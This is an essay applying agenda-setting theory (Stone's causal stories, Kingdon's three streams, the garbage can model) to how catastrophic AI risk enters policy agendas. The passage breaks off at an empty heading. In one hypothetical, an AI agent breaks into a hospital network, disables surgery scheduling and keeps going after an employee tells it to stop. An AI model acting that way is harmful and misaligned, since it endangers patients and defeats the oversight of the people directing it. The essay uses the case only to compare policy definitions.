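# Agenda-setting theory and AI risk policy: why reframed problems attract unintended solutions

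## What agenda-setting theory studies, and why it bears on AI risk

Agenda-setting theory, a branch of political science, studies how governments come to pay attention to some issues and not others, and what kind of policy that attention produces. Its starting point is that officials face far more issues than they have the time, money or staff to deal with, so most issues wait, some for decades. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) traces the field from early criticism of the idea that policymaking moves in orderly steps, through the work of John Kingdon in the 1980s and of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones in the 1990s, to recent studies of AI legislation.

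Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage of similar scale, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. Like other problems, it competes for officials' attention, but the people most worried about it often think they will get further by talking about something else.

### The basic terms

A condition is any state of affairs that people might dislike. It becomes a problem, in Kingdon's sense, once people think somebody ought to do something about it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Discussion Questions for 17.317, U.S. Social Policy* use prescription drugs as the example. Older Americans lived for decades without drug coverage under Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly, before Congress treated the gap as a problem.

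In 2025 AI was somewhere between the two. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet few people raised this concern unprompted, and in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

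The agenda is the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Different bodies have different agendas. In the summer of 2026, AI was on the agenda of committees in the US Congress but not yet on the full House's. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

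A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and leaves out others. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three frames for AI's future, using one text for each. The texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, on the case for faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which belongs to a critical school more concerned with harms AI already causes. When rival groups promote competing frames, scholars call it a framing contest, a term that *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) traces to research on political activism.

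A frame that catches on may become a policy image, the widely shared understanding of a policy. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes such images as part factual information and part emotional appeal. Most Americans once associated civilian nuclear power with progress and expertise, and later with danger. In AI policy, "the race with China" is such an image, with a factual part (the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025) and an emotional one (an influential Trump donor called that release a Sputnik moment).

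A venue is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, agency, court or state legislature. Baumgartner and colleagues note that a problem stuck at the national level can sometimes move in the states. This happened with AI during a period of federal gridlock. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report nearly 150 AI-related bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022.

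A policy subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly make policy in one area, along with their usual definitions and tools. When Colorado considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing in 2021, most of the witnesses were people who regularly testify about insurance. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or wanted drastic changes, a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote.

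A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that works to promote a proposal and attach it to a problem. The AI company Anthropic acted as one in the autumn of 2026, when it circulated a draft federal AI bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already under discussion. Entrepreneurs often have a stake in the solution they promote.

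### The puzzle

The evidence that other topics win more support than extinction risk is fairly consistent. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, came last in every demographic group. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised test on 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the least mobilising frame, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and ended the project.

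That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because signing a petition is much easier than going to a march, and message tests only measure what people say they would do. But there is a hint of the same pattern in Congress. Signé summarises a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, who found that policymakers' attention to AI followed public attention on social media, but only when the public was discussing economics and not AI's ethical implications.

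Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigning on everyday concerns will make AI matter more to voters in general, which will create demand for measures against the larger risks too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, on the need to "take side roads to get to the destination".

Public concern about other AI harms may not lead to policies that address existential risk. A legislator who hears from frightened parents will look for ways to protect children from chatbots, but the parents' fear is no particular reason to require tests of whether an unreleased model could help design a pathogen. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that he expects a popular movement to change the debate for the worse. He also told Transformer that a movement trying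 to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* gives this worry some support. It reports that the groups hostile to the industry disagree about the threat and the remedy, and that some of them dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype.

Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the result. He argues that if existential risk is last on the public's list of concerns, staying out of coalitions will not keep it on the agenda. Both men could be right, since a concern can drop out of a law either because its advocates joined a coalition or because they stayed out of one.

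Whittlestone makes a narrower recommendation in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She suggests looking for measures that reduce AI risk and also "genuinely" serve another goal, and she rejects promoting safety policy under false pretences. This approach is honest, but it also has a practical benefit. If a measure really serves both goals, officials who care only about the other one have less reason to remove the part that matters for safety.

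Advocates can also argue about catastrophic risk directly, without reframing it. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The other signatories included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which is an AI safety group. The signatories asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and listed child-safety rules for chatbots as a separate issue that also deserved attention. The letter followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written the same month, described the earlier backlash as centred on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, and the politics as shifting fast. Message tests from 2025 may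 therefore understate how effective a direct argument can be now.

### Three outcomes of reframing

Many bills never pass. When advocates have argued on grounds other than their original concern and a bill does pass, the way to classify the result is to compare the duties in the final text with those the advocates first wanted.

Sometimes the intended measure passes under another stated purpose, with a different title, findings and public defence but the same duties. This could plausibly happen with government testing of advanced models. Whittlestone observes that safety concerns often motivate this work, but that a government might equally want it for national security or to spot useful technology early. A near example is Britain's 2025 renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, allows that this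 could be largely a change of brand. But the institute also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so some of the content changed along with the name.

Sometimes a weaker version of a proposal passes. Jacobson and colleagues describe a case unrelated to catastrophic risk, a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free from bias. Opponents in committee denied that the bias existed or called it speculative. The sponsor and his main ally, Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, then shifted their argument to transparency, and Clayton urged legislators to require at least that. The legislature removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the tools' documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

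For anyone concerned about racial bias, Idaho got a weaker law. But Clayton's members sell bail insurance, and risk-assessment software threatened their business because it could lead to defendants being released without bail. The amended law may have been close to what they wanted all along. So the classification depends on whose intention one starts from, and a coalition behind a bill will usually have several intentions.

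Sometimes a different measure passes. The Pennsylvania petition stopped a building. A law on children's use of chatbots might require age checks or a response to talk of suicide. Both may be worth having, but they don't change what a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, must do before it trains the next one. This is the hardest of the three outcomes for advocates to notice, because they were part of a campaign that won.

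### From ChatGPT to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Prominent researchers and company heads signed it.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States launched its own AI safety institute. A summit in Seoul in May 2024 kept the safety theme.
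- February 2025: France named its summit the AI Action Summit and concentrated on economic opportunity. The US and Britain declined to sign the summit statement, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety. India's summit a year later bore the title AI Impact Summit.
- 2024 and 2025: states went on legislating. Colorado adopted a major AI law in 2024. Texas, Utah and California added more in 2025, including a California transparency law for frontier developers. Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws but did not enact one.
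- June 2026: two members of the House, one from each party, proposed a federal framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- September 2026: senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
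- 4 December 2026: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress. None was law, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House had meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The theories and their questions

Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, AI systems became more capable, but governments talked less about their dangers. Kraus attributes much of this drop in attention to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. He adds that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, while the French start-up Mistral was emerging as a national champion. Agenda-setting scholars have several theories about why a problem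 can slip down the agenda while the underlying condition grows worse.

Scholars of problem definition study why describing a problem in one way makes some remedies seem relevant and rules out others. Kingdon's multiple streams framework concerns where remedies come from, and in particular how an existing proposal becomes the answer to a new problem. Research on focusing events (sudden, visible harms) and policy windows (short periods when a proposal can pass) examines timing. Research on venue shopping, the practice of moving an issue to the institution most likely to decide it favourably, examines how much the result depends on who decides. Baumgartner and Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why policy can barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. Research on layering, conversion and drift examines how a measure's effect can change after adoption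 even when nobody repeals it.

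## How the definition of a problem selects its remedies

Opponents in politics rarely agree beforehand on what they are arguing about. E. E. Schattschneider (1960), in *The Semi-Sovereign People*, concluded from this that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Suppose a committee has to choose between two ways of labelling AI-generated images. A member who wants limits on how companies train their models cannot get them through this vote, because neither option includes any. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on the book, calls this contest over what to argue about the "conflict of conflicts".

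Schattschneider was mainly interested in who wins. Later scholars asked how a definition leads to a particular law, and they began by breaking problem definitions into their parts.

### What a problem definition contains

*The Politics of Problem Definition* (1994), by the American political scientists David Rochefort and Roger Cobb, lists the parts of a problem definition. The first is the problem's cause. Others are how severe the problem is, how many people it affects, how new it is, how close to home it feels and whether it is a crisis. A definition also describes the people affected, who may seem to the audience to deserve help or to have brought the problem on themselves. It also reflects whether the person offering it cares more about reaching a goal or about using the right means. For example, someone who objects to government licences on principle will still object if told that licences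 work. Finally, a definition covers whether a solution exists, whether people would accept it and whether it is affordable.

On this list, catastrophic AI risk does well on severity and novelty but badly on most of the rest. The catastrophe hasn't happened, so there are no victims to count. Everybody is at risk, so no particular group has a reason to organise. But a teenager harmed by a chatbot has parents who can testify, and legislators know the company's name. *Global priority for the care of orphans and other vulnerable children*, which draws on research into why some health issues win political attention, makes the similar point that issues do better when they affect people whom society views sympathetically and look fairly simple to address. This may explain part of the gap in message tests between child safety and extinction.

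Drawing attention to a problem doesn't determine its remedy. *Framing and the health policy process*, a research review, notes that a frame can rule out some policy responses and influence who counts as a legitimate participant. Both effects depend heavily on the cause attributed to the problem, the first item in Rochefort and Cobb's list.

### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone explained how this works in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). People who want government action have to persuade others that a bad condition is somebody's doing and not simply fate. They do this with a causal story, an account of how the harm came about and who could have prevented it. Stone sorts these stories by whether anyone was directing the action and whether anyone wanted the result:

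- **Accident.** Nobody directed what happened and nobody wanted it. Floods and earthquakes are the usual examples.
- **Intention.** Somebody acted deliberately and wanted the harm, or knowingly caused it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution.
- **Inadvertence.** Somebody acted deliberately, but the harm was a side effect they hadn't foreseen, or it came from carelessness.
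- **Mechanical cause.** Somebody wanted the result, but a machine, or a person who merely followed orders, carried it out.

Road deaths show how the way a problem is explained leads to a remedy. Every crash has several causes, including the driver, the car, the road and the weather. For decades American officials mostly blamed the driver, so the remedies came from the police and state licensing offices, which could use fines, licences and safety lessons to change how people drove. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused car makers of selling designs they knew to be dangerous. If manufacturers were responsible for the same crashes, the old remedies were not enough, because a traffic officer has no power over how a company designs a steering column. In 1966 Congress gave federal officials the power to set safety standards for new cars.

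People go from a cause to a culprit, then to whoever has authority over that culprit, and then to the tools that authority already uses. Because the later steps depend on the cause, the accused and their accusers argue over it. A company in trouble will describe the harm as an accident or, failing that, as an honest mistake, while its critics will look for a memo proving that managers knew. Stone pays special attention to calculated risks, where a company foresees some harm and goes ahead anyway. Both sides can then truthfully defend their accounts, because the company never wanted anyone to get hurt but knew some people would.

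One common account of AI risk is that competition pushes every developer to cut corners, including those who would prefer to go slower. This may well be right, but Stone thought complex explanations like this were of little use in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene.

*The Stories We Govern By* compares three accounts of AI's future that blame different culprits and therefore propose different remedies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute blames AI laboratories for not taking the danger seriously, and wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development. Andreessen blames regulators and sceptics for holding technology back, and wants them to stop. The Distributed AI Research Institute objects to market-driven technology and the hierarchies behind it. *The Stories We Govern By* describes the institute's remedy as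 refusing harmful systems and giving more control to the communities they affect.

### One break-in, five definitions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, to chase unpaid medical bills. The agent needs a record it can't get. It finds a known flaw in a hospital's network, takes a staff password and gets in. While copying files, it disables the system that schedules operations, and the hospital cancels surgery for two days. Investigators later learn that the agent carried on after an employee of the company told it to stop, and that some of its traffic passed through a rented server abroad. Each of the following definitions fits the facts of this hypothetical case.

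The incident could be defined as a security failure. The hospital had known about the flaw for months and hadn't repaired it, which in Stone's scheme is inadvertence through neglect. The Department of Health and Human Services already enforces security rules for patient data, so the natural response is to tighten them. This definition is strong because a human attacker would have found the same flaw, but tighter security rules would require nothing of the company that trained the model.

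The incident could also be defined as a product defect, because the developer sold an agent that breaks into computers when it gets stuck. The hospital sues, and a court awards damages. Fear of further lawsuits may then lead developers to test their products more carefully before selling them. This remedy comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk, but it has two gaps. A model that a developer uses only internally may never count as a product, and damages come after the harm, which is too late if nobody can recover from it.

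The break-in could be a crime. Perhaps a manager at the billing company wanted the records and didn't mind how the agent got them. The agent is then a mechanical cause, like a crowbar, and the case belongs to the FBI and the Justice Department. Lawmakers might lengthen sentences or require developers to check who their customers are. But prosecutors will struggle if nobody meant the agent to break in, because computer-crime law generally requires intent.

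The incident could be defined as a loss of control, in which the agent did something nobody had asked for and carried on after an order to stop. Stone classes machines that run amok as accidents, for which nobody is to blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI in bail decisions, cites experiments in which people under some conditions blamed robots about as much as humans. But blaming the machine doesn't lead to a remedy, because a court can't usefully fine a model. Advocates who want a remedy therefore have to argue that the developer chose to release a system it knew it couldn't reliably stop. The accident then becomes a calculated risk, and it makes sense to require tests and a working means of shutdown.

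The problem could also be defined as a foreign threat, since the rented server suggests that a hostile government may have steered the agent. Intelligence agencies then take over, and the remedies are sanctions, export controls and more money for cyber defence. American developers look like allies in a contest, so officials may decide to help them move faster. Boine, in an essay on narratives in AI law, argues that such stories determine what policymakers do and don't regulate. One of Boine's examples is the story that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, spurred America's own space programme.

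| Definition | Party blamed | Institution in charge | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | The hospital | Department of Health and Human Services | Stricter security rules for hospitals |
| Product defect | The developer, as seller | Courts; Federal Trade Commission | Damages, warnings, tests before sale |
| Crime | Whoever set the agent to work | FBI; Justice Department | Prosecution, longer sentences, identity checks on customers |
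| Loss of control | The developer, as trainer of the model | No settled home; the Commerce Department's AI institute comes closest | Tests before training or release, incident reports, proof of a working shutdown |
| Foreign threat | A hostile government | Intelligence agencies; Commerce Department | Sanctions, export controls, cyber defence |

The definition that matters most for catastrophic risk has the weakest institution behind it. Hospital security, product liability and computer crime each have officials who know from the start how to respond. A government can act on several definitions at once, but officials have limited time, and a legislature that has just passed a hospital security law can say it has dealt with the incident.

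### Ethics in federal AI strategy, 2016 to 2020

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides evidence of what happens between naming a problem and writing a remedy. It examines the US government's early AI strategy through 63 documents that the federal government had collected on AI.gov. The documents date from 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT, and most came from executive agencies, so the study doesn't describe current policy or cover what Congress was doing.

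Schiff coded about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph, for the problems, solutions and frames that appeared. His codebook had 16 problems, 16 solutions and three frames: innovation, ethics and geopolitics. He classed problems such as workforce skills and military security as traditional, and problems such as bias, inequality and human rights as transformative. Privacy, safety and trust were hybrids because officials could discuss them as either. Schiff did all the coding himself, so there is no measure of how much a second coder would have agreed with him.

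The ethics frame appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, the innovation frame in 59 and the geopolitics frame in 37. But when Schiff counted which frame each document used most, innovation came first in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only 4. Similarly, bias and fairness came up in 41 documents, yet all five transformative problems together made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. Four traditional solutions accounted for 53% of the solutions mentioned: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training. Officials tended to discuss ethics in introductions and mission statements, and less in their proposals.

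The concern also shifted from biased software to public distrust of it. The Department of Commerce worried that if people suspected AI systems of bias, society might be slower to adopt them. The Department of Homeland Security hoped that transparency would produce "an educated and supportive American public". In Stone's terms, the obstacle is now a distrustful public, so the remedy is to educate and reassure people.

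Schiff offers three tentative explanations. Some ethical demands, such as tackling inequality, went beyond what American officials found acceptable. Others lacked a technical fix. The National Institute of Standards and Technology reported broad agreement that ethics should play a part in AI standards, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Agencies also interpreted general commitments in light of their usual work. The highway safety agency, for example, is comfortable with the safety of self-driving cars but has no means of addressing inequality. Schiff also allows a kinder interpretation, that turning a broad ideal such as privacy into routine engineering may be a necessary step towards acting on it.

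AI ethics and catastrophic risk are different concerns, so these counts are at most an analogy. But Schiff also looked for well-known warnings about AI from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and found hardly any.

The imbalance continued after 2020. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from 18 state committees on AI. The committees called for responsible AI and acknowledged both benefits and risks, but gave more weight to the benefits and were often brief and vague about the risks.

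### Britain's turn in 2023

In Britain the idea of AI as a danger did reach the top of government. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that, after new generative models set off public fears, the government changed its approach to AI in response to a sense of crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. In March 2023 ministers had published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and left AI to existing regulators. By November they were hosting the Bletchley summit and setting up an institute to test advanced models.

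The fears weren't the only possible motive, since a summit also gave Britain a leading role, somewhere between an American approach centred on growth and a European one centred on safety. Still, the remedy fits quite well with an account of the problem in which the technology was the danger and humanity was the potential victim, but no company had yet done anything wrong. Ministers invited the developers to Bletchley as partners, and the companies agreed to government testing voluntarily.

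The threat frame didn't stay dominant. *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (Critch and Luke, 2025) describes a government that presents AI as a tool for economic growth, a more efficient state and better public services.

### How far advocates can choose

If a problem's definition does so much to select its remedy, advocates have reason to look for a better definition. The political scientist William Riker thought that skilled politicians do this all the time. In one of his cases, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. He couldn't win by arguing that the gas was dangerous, because most senators were relieved that it wasn't coming to their own states. So he argued that the Nixon administration had ignored a resolution requiring it to consult the Senate, and enough senators cared about that for him to win. He got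 the remedy he wanted because he had changed the argument for a ban without changing what the ban would do.

Riker chose his cases because the manoeuvre worked, so they can't show how often it works. The best evidence on that comes from a project on Washington lobbying that Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors published as a book in 2009. *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier conference paper from the project, reported the figures on reframing. The researchers drew a random sample of interest groups from lobbying records and asked a lobbyist at each what he or she had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the sale of bear organs. They interviewed 315 people, then returned to each issue 18 to 24 months later to see whether the terms of the debate had changed.

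Of the 98 issues, 94 had not been reframed. Three had been partially reframed and one completely, a total of 4%, or about 5% excluding issues already settled when the interviews took place. Even this may overstate what lobbyists can do. The one complete reframing concerned a tax on telephone bills, which phone companies wanted Congress to abolish. When the economy weakened, legislators didn't want to lose $5 billion a year, and the discussion turned to the need for revenue. The phone companies were hurt by the weak economy, not by anyone's skill at framing. Lobbyists had their clearest success in the debate on taxing internet sales, where physical shops added an argument about fairness between businesses.

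Berry and colleagues give several reasons why reframing is so rare. Opponents fight back, and groups have spent years collecting evidence for their existing arguments. Their coalition partners would also have to agree to a new argument, and a lobbyist who keeps returning to the same office with a different story loses credibility. Policy changed more often than the arguments about it, with some change on 41% of the issues during the research.

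The researchers couldn't tell how often anyone had tried to reframe an issue, so the 4% is not a success rate. The study also covered only two years. In the debate on capital punishment, an argument about innocent people on death row took many years to dominate press coverage, and a two-year study would probably have missed the change.

The researchers studied only reframing, which is a more important limit for AI policy. Most of their issues already had established sides and familiar arguments, and the researchers stressed that their design couldn't show how an issue is first defined. New issues should be more open to competing definitions, because fewer people have built careers and coalitions around a single definition. Schiff likewise suggests that AI's many uses and uncertain effects leave room for interpretation.

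This openness also makes the first choice of definition more important. If early definitions tend to last, an advocate who introduces AI to a legislator as a child-safety problem may have trouble explaining two years later that the real worry was loss of control.

A single advocate doesn't usually choose the definition, either. Junk and Rasmussen (2019), in *Framing by the Flock*, studied news coverage of lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries. Frames affected an advocate's success when a whole camp of like-minded advocates backed them, but not when individuals used them alone. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) discuss the French referendum of 2005 on a European Union treaty, in which public attention settled almost entirely on the loss of jobs to cheap foreign labour. They doubt that any lobbyist's strategy could explain this. People worried about catastrophic AI risk use all five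 definitions of the hospital break-in, sometimes in the same speech. If Junk and Rasmussen are right, using so many definitions probably weakens each one.

### The prediction

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of state AI policy, offers some early evidence on whom remedies target. Gaikwad and colleagues draw on Stone for what they call the agent test, in which they check whom a causal story identifies before anyone has written a remedy. They examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviewed members of North Carolina's AI council. The enforcement provisions they found targeted offenders, creators and developers. For harms from the state's own AI systems, North Carolina's plan had only recommendations. Another state document tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives those people no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues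 explain this pattern partly by divided authority and limited capacity. One would also expect it when officials would have to name their own agencies as the culprit.

The prediction is that an AI law will place its duties on whoever is blamed in the prevailing account of the problem. If the law follows a chatbot's harm to a teenager, its duties should fall on the companies that offer chatbots to the public. A fair test requires identifying the culprit from the hearings and speeches before reading the duties in the final text, because it is too easy to start from the remedy and find a story to match. A child-protection law that required frontier developers to test their models before training the next ones would count against the prediction, unless its supporters had also blamed developers for the way they train.

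## How ready-made solutions attach to new problems: Kingdon's three streams

Legislators who want to act within months can't wait for a new remedy, so they usually adopt one that already exists, which may have been designed for a different problem. In Stone's account, by contrast, people explain a harm first and the remedy follows from the explanation. The idea that solutions can come before problems reached political science from research on how universities make decisions.

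### The garbage can model

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied organisations they called organized anarchies. Their members have no consistent set of goals, don't fully understand how the organisation works, and drift in and out of decisions depending on what else they have to do. When a university department hires a professor, for example, people bring old grievances and favourite projects as well as opinions on the candidates. Cohen and colleagues compared such a decision to a garbage can into which people throw problems and solutions as they produce them. Which problems and solutions end up together depends a good deal on timing and on what other decisions are open.

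They also thought that solutions had producers of their own. They described the computer as "an answer actively looking for a question". The people who sell computers look for problems that computers could solve, so an organisation doesn't simply discover the computer when its payroll gets out of hand.

Cohen and colleagues then wrote a computer simulation. Each simulated organisation had 10 decision makers and ran for 20 periods. One new choice to make and two new problems arrived in each of the first 10 periods. Decision makers had a limited supply of energy, which stood for time and attention, and every problem that attached to a choice raised the energy needed to make it. Decision makers put their energy into whichever open choice was closest to completion, and problems moved to that choice as well. The researchers varied who could take part in which choices, which problems people could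 raise where, how much energy each decision maker had, and how much energy the problems demanded. Three settings for each of these four variables, combined with four orders of arrival, gave 324 runs.

A decision in the model might solve nothing because a choice needed less energy once its problems had moved elsewhere. The ten decision makers had 5.5 units of energy per period between them, but only 60% of it was effective, which left 3.3. At the middle setting each problem required 2.2 units, so a choice with three problems attached required 6.6, or two periods of everybody's effort. If all three problems moved to another choice, the energy required fell to zero and the decision could be made at once.

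Cohen and colleagues called this decision by flight. In a decision by oversight, people make a new choice quickly, before any problem attaches to it. They put in enough work to deal with the problems in front of them only in a decision by resolution. On average, the simulated organisations left 1.0 of their 10 choices unmade and 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved, and 40% of choices resolved at least one problem. That share was 58% when each problem could attach to only one choice, because flight was then difficult, and 26% when any problem could attach to any choice. Hierarchical organisations made 86% of their important early choices by flight or oversight.

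A large AI bill would fit the garbage can model well. Legislators could attach worries about children, copyright, jobs and electricity prices to it, and each would make the bill harder to pass. Its sponsors might get it through only after most of those worries had moved to other bills.

In 2001 Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts published a critique in the American Political Science Review. They reran the computer program and found that the simulated people moved in lockstep, unlike the loose and unpredictable process that Cohen and colleagues had described in words. They concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible, and that the verbal theory was a poor foundation for further research. The lockstep could arise because people who may all take part in everything and who follow the same rule will all pick the same choice. Cohen and colleagues had noticed that decision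 makers and problems tracked each other from choice to choice, but they presented this as a property of organisations.

Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' plan to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit, and accused them of "unproductive tribal warfare". He saw his own work as part of an effort to find the limits of explanations in which people choose means to suit their ends. Healy (2010), in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review*, quotes a later rejoinder from sociology that such critics assume rules exist because powerful people want them carried out, and are then baffled when a rule and everyday practice differ for decades. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's outlook, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the simulation.

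A more important limit here is that the simulation contains no separate solutions. Cohen and colleagues reduced them to that 60% figure, so none of the 324 runs could show a solution becoming attached to a problem. In *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Fioretti and Lomi (2008) later built a new version from the verbal theory, with its four kinds of object. But the famous line about answers and questions came from observing organisations, not from the simulation, and John Kingdon's evidence for it in national politics was also observational.

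### Kingdon's three streams

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. He found the federal government more orderly than the organizations in the garbage can model, but he kept the model's idea that problems and solutions have separate origins. He described three streams.

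The problem stream consists of the conditions that people are trying to get officials to treat as problems. Officials learn about them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from complaints about existing programmes and from focusing events. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, use the term "problem broker" for someone who persuades officials that a condition needs attention. A problem broker may have no remedy to offer.

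The policy stream consists of proposals. Civil servants, academics, congressional staff and interest-group analysts circulate, criticise and combine them, often for years and often while nobody in power is interested. Kingdon compared this to the primeval soup in which molecules bumped into each other before life began.

The politics stream includes elections, party majorities, pressure from interest groups and the national mood, by which Kingdon meant officials' sense of what the public wants. That sense can be wrong. Reimut Zohlnhöfer (2016) used politicians' memoirs to show that key figures in Germany's labour-market reforms had misjudged the mood.

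A proposal is most likely to reach the agenda when somebody joins it to a problem while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called this coupling, and it is the main work of policy entrepreneurs. Herweg and colleagues describe policymaking in this framework as "solutions looking for suitable problems". Ambiguity, which they distinguish from uncertainty, makes coupling possible. More information reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which of several reasonable descriptions of the same event officials should act on. Even if investigators learned everything about the hypothetical hospital break-in, all five definitions of it would still fit.

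### What a proposal has to survive

Most proposals never leave the policy stream. Kingdon thought that specialists discarded proposals that offended the values of people in the field, cost too much or wouldn't work in practice. Proposals also did better if elected officials seemed likely to accept them.

For a proposal to be technically feasible, someone must be able to say what an inspector would do to enforce it, beyond showing that it is possible in principle. A law that required developers to publish the results of whatever tests they had run would easily meet this standard, but one that required them to prove that a model could never escape human control would not, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof. The National Institute of Standards and Technology described the same problem when it admitted that it wasn't clear how to put ethics into AI standards.

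Which values are acceptable depends on who the specialists are. Researchers who think a model could cause a catastrophe may find it obvious that a developer should need permission to train such a model. Many technology officials see that requirement as a threat to innovation and will look for a reason to prefer something else. Cost includes what the government spends and, in practice, what an industry with effective lobbyists says it will lose.

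These tests create a difficulty for reframing that better messages can't fix. Suppose advocates succeed in alarming legislators about chatbots and children. The legislators then look to the policy stream for a remedy and find age checks, warnings and parental controls, which have already passed the tests. A proposal for testing frontier models won't be available unless someone has spent the preceding years making it workable and affordable. Kingdon called this preparatory work "softening up". It involves hearings, reports, drafts and many conversations, and it has to happen before the issue gets legislators' attention.

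### Starting from a problem or from a solution

Coupling can start from a problem, as when officials face one that they think could lose them the next election and ask who has an answer. Nikolaos Zahariadis called this consequential coupling. It can also start from a solution, as when an advocate or a new government arrives with a proposal and looks for a problem that would justify it, which he called doctrinal coupling.

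An outside observer could probably tell whether officials started from a problem or from a solution. Officials who started from a problem would likely compare several proposals and drop any that clearly wouldn't reduce the harm. If they started from a solution, the proposal would likely stay much the same while the reasons given for it changed.

Real cases tend to be mixed. In 2020 COVID-19 spread through German slaughterhouses, where many workers were employed by subcontractors and lived in crowded housing. Germany responded by banning subcontracted labour in the core work of large meat plants. The infections prompted the search for a remedy, but trade unions had been campaigning against subcontracting long before the virus. Möck, Vogeler and colleagues (2022), in *Relational coupling of multiple streams*, used the case to study coupling, which they think scholars have neglected in favour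 of policy windows and entrepreneurs. The case also shows that one has to know who approached whom to tell whether people started from the problem or the solution, because the age of the remedy is weak evidence.

### From the agenda to a decision

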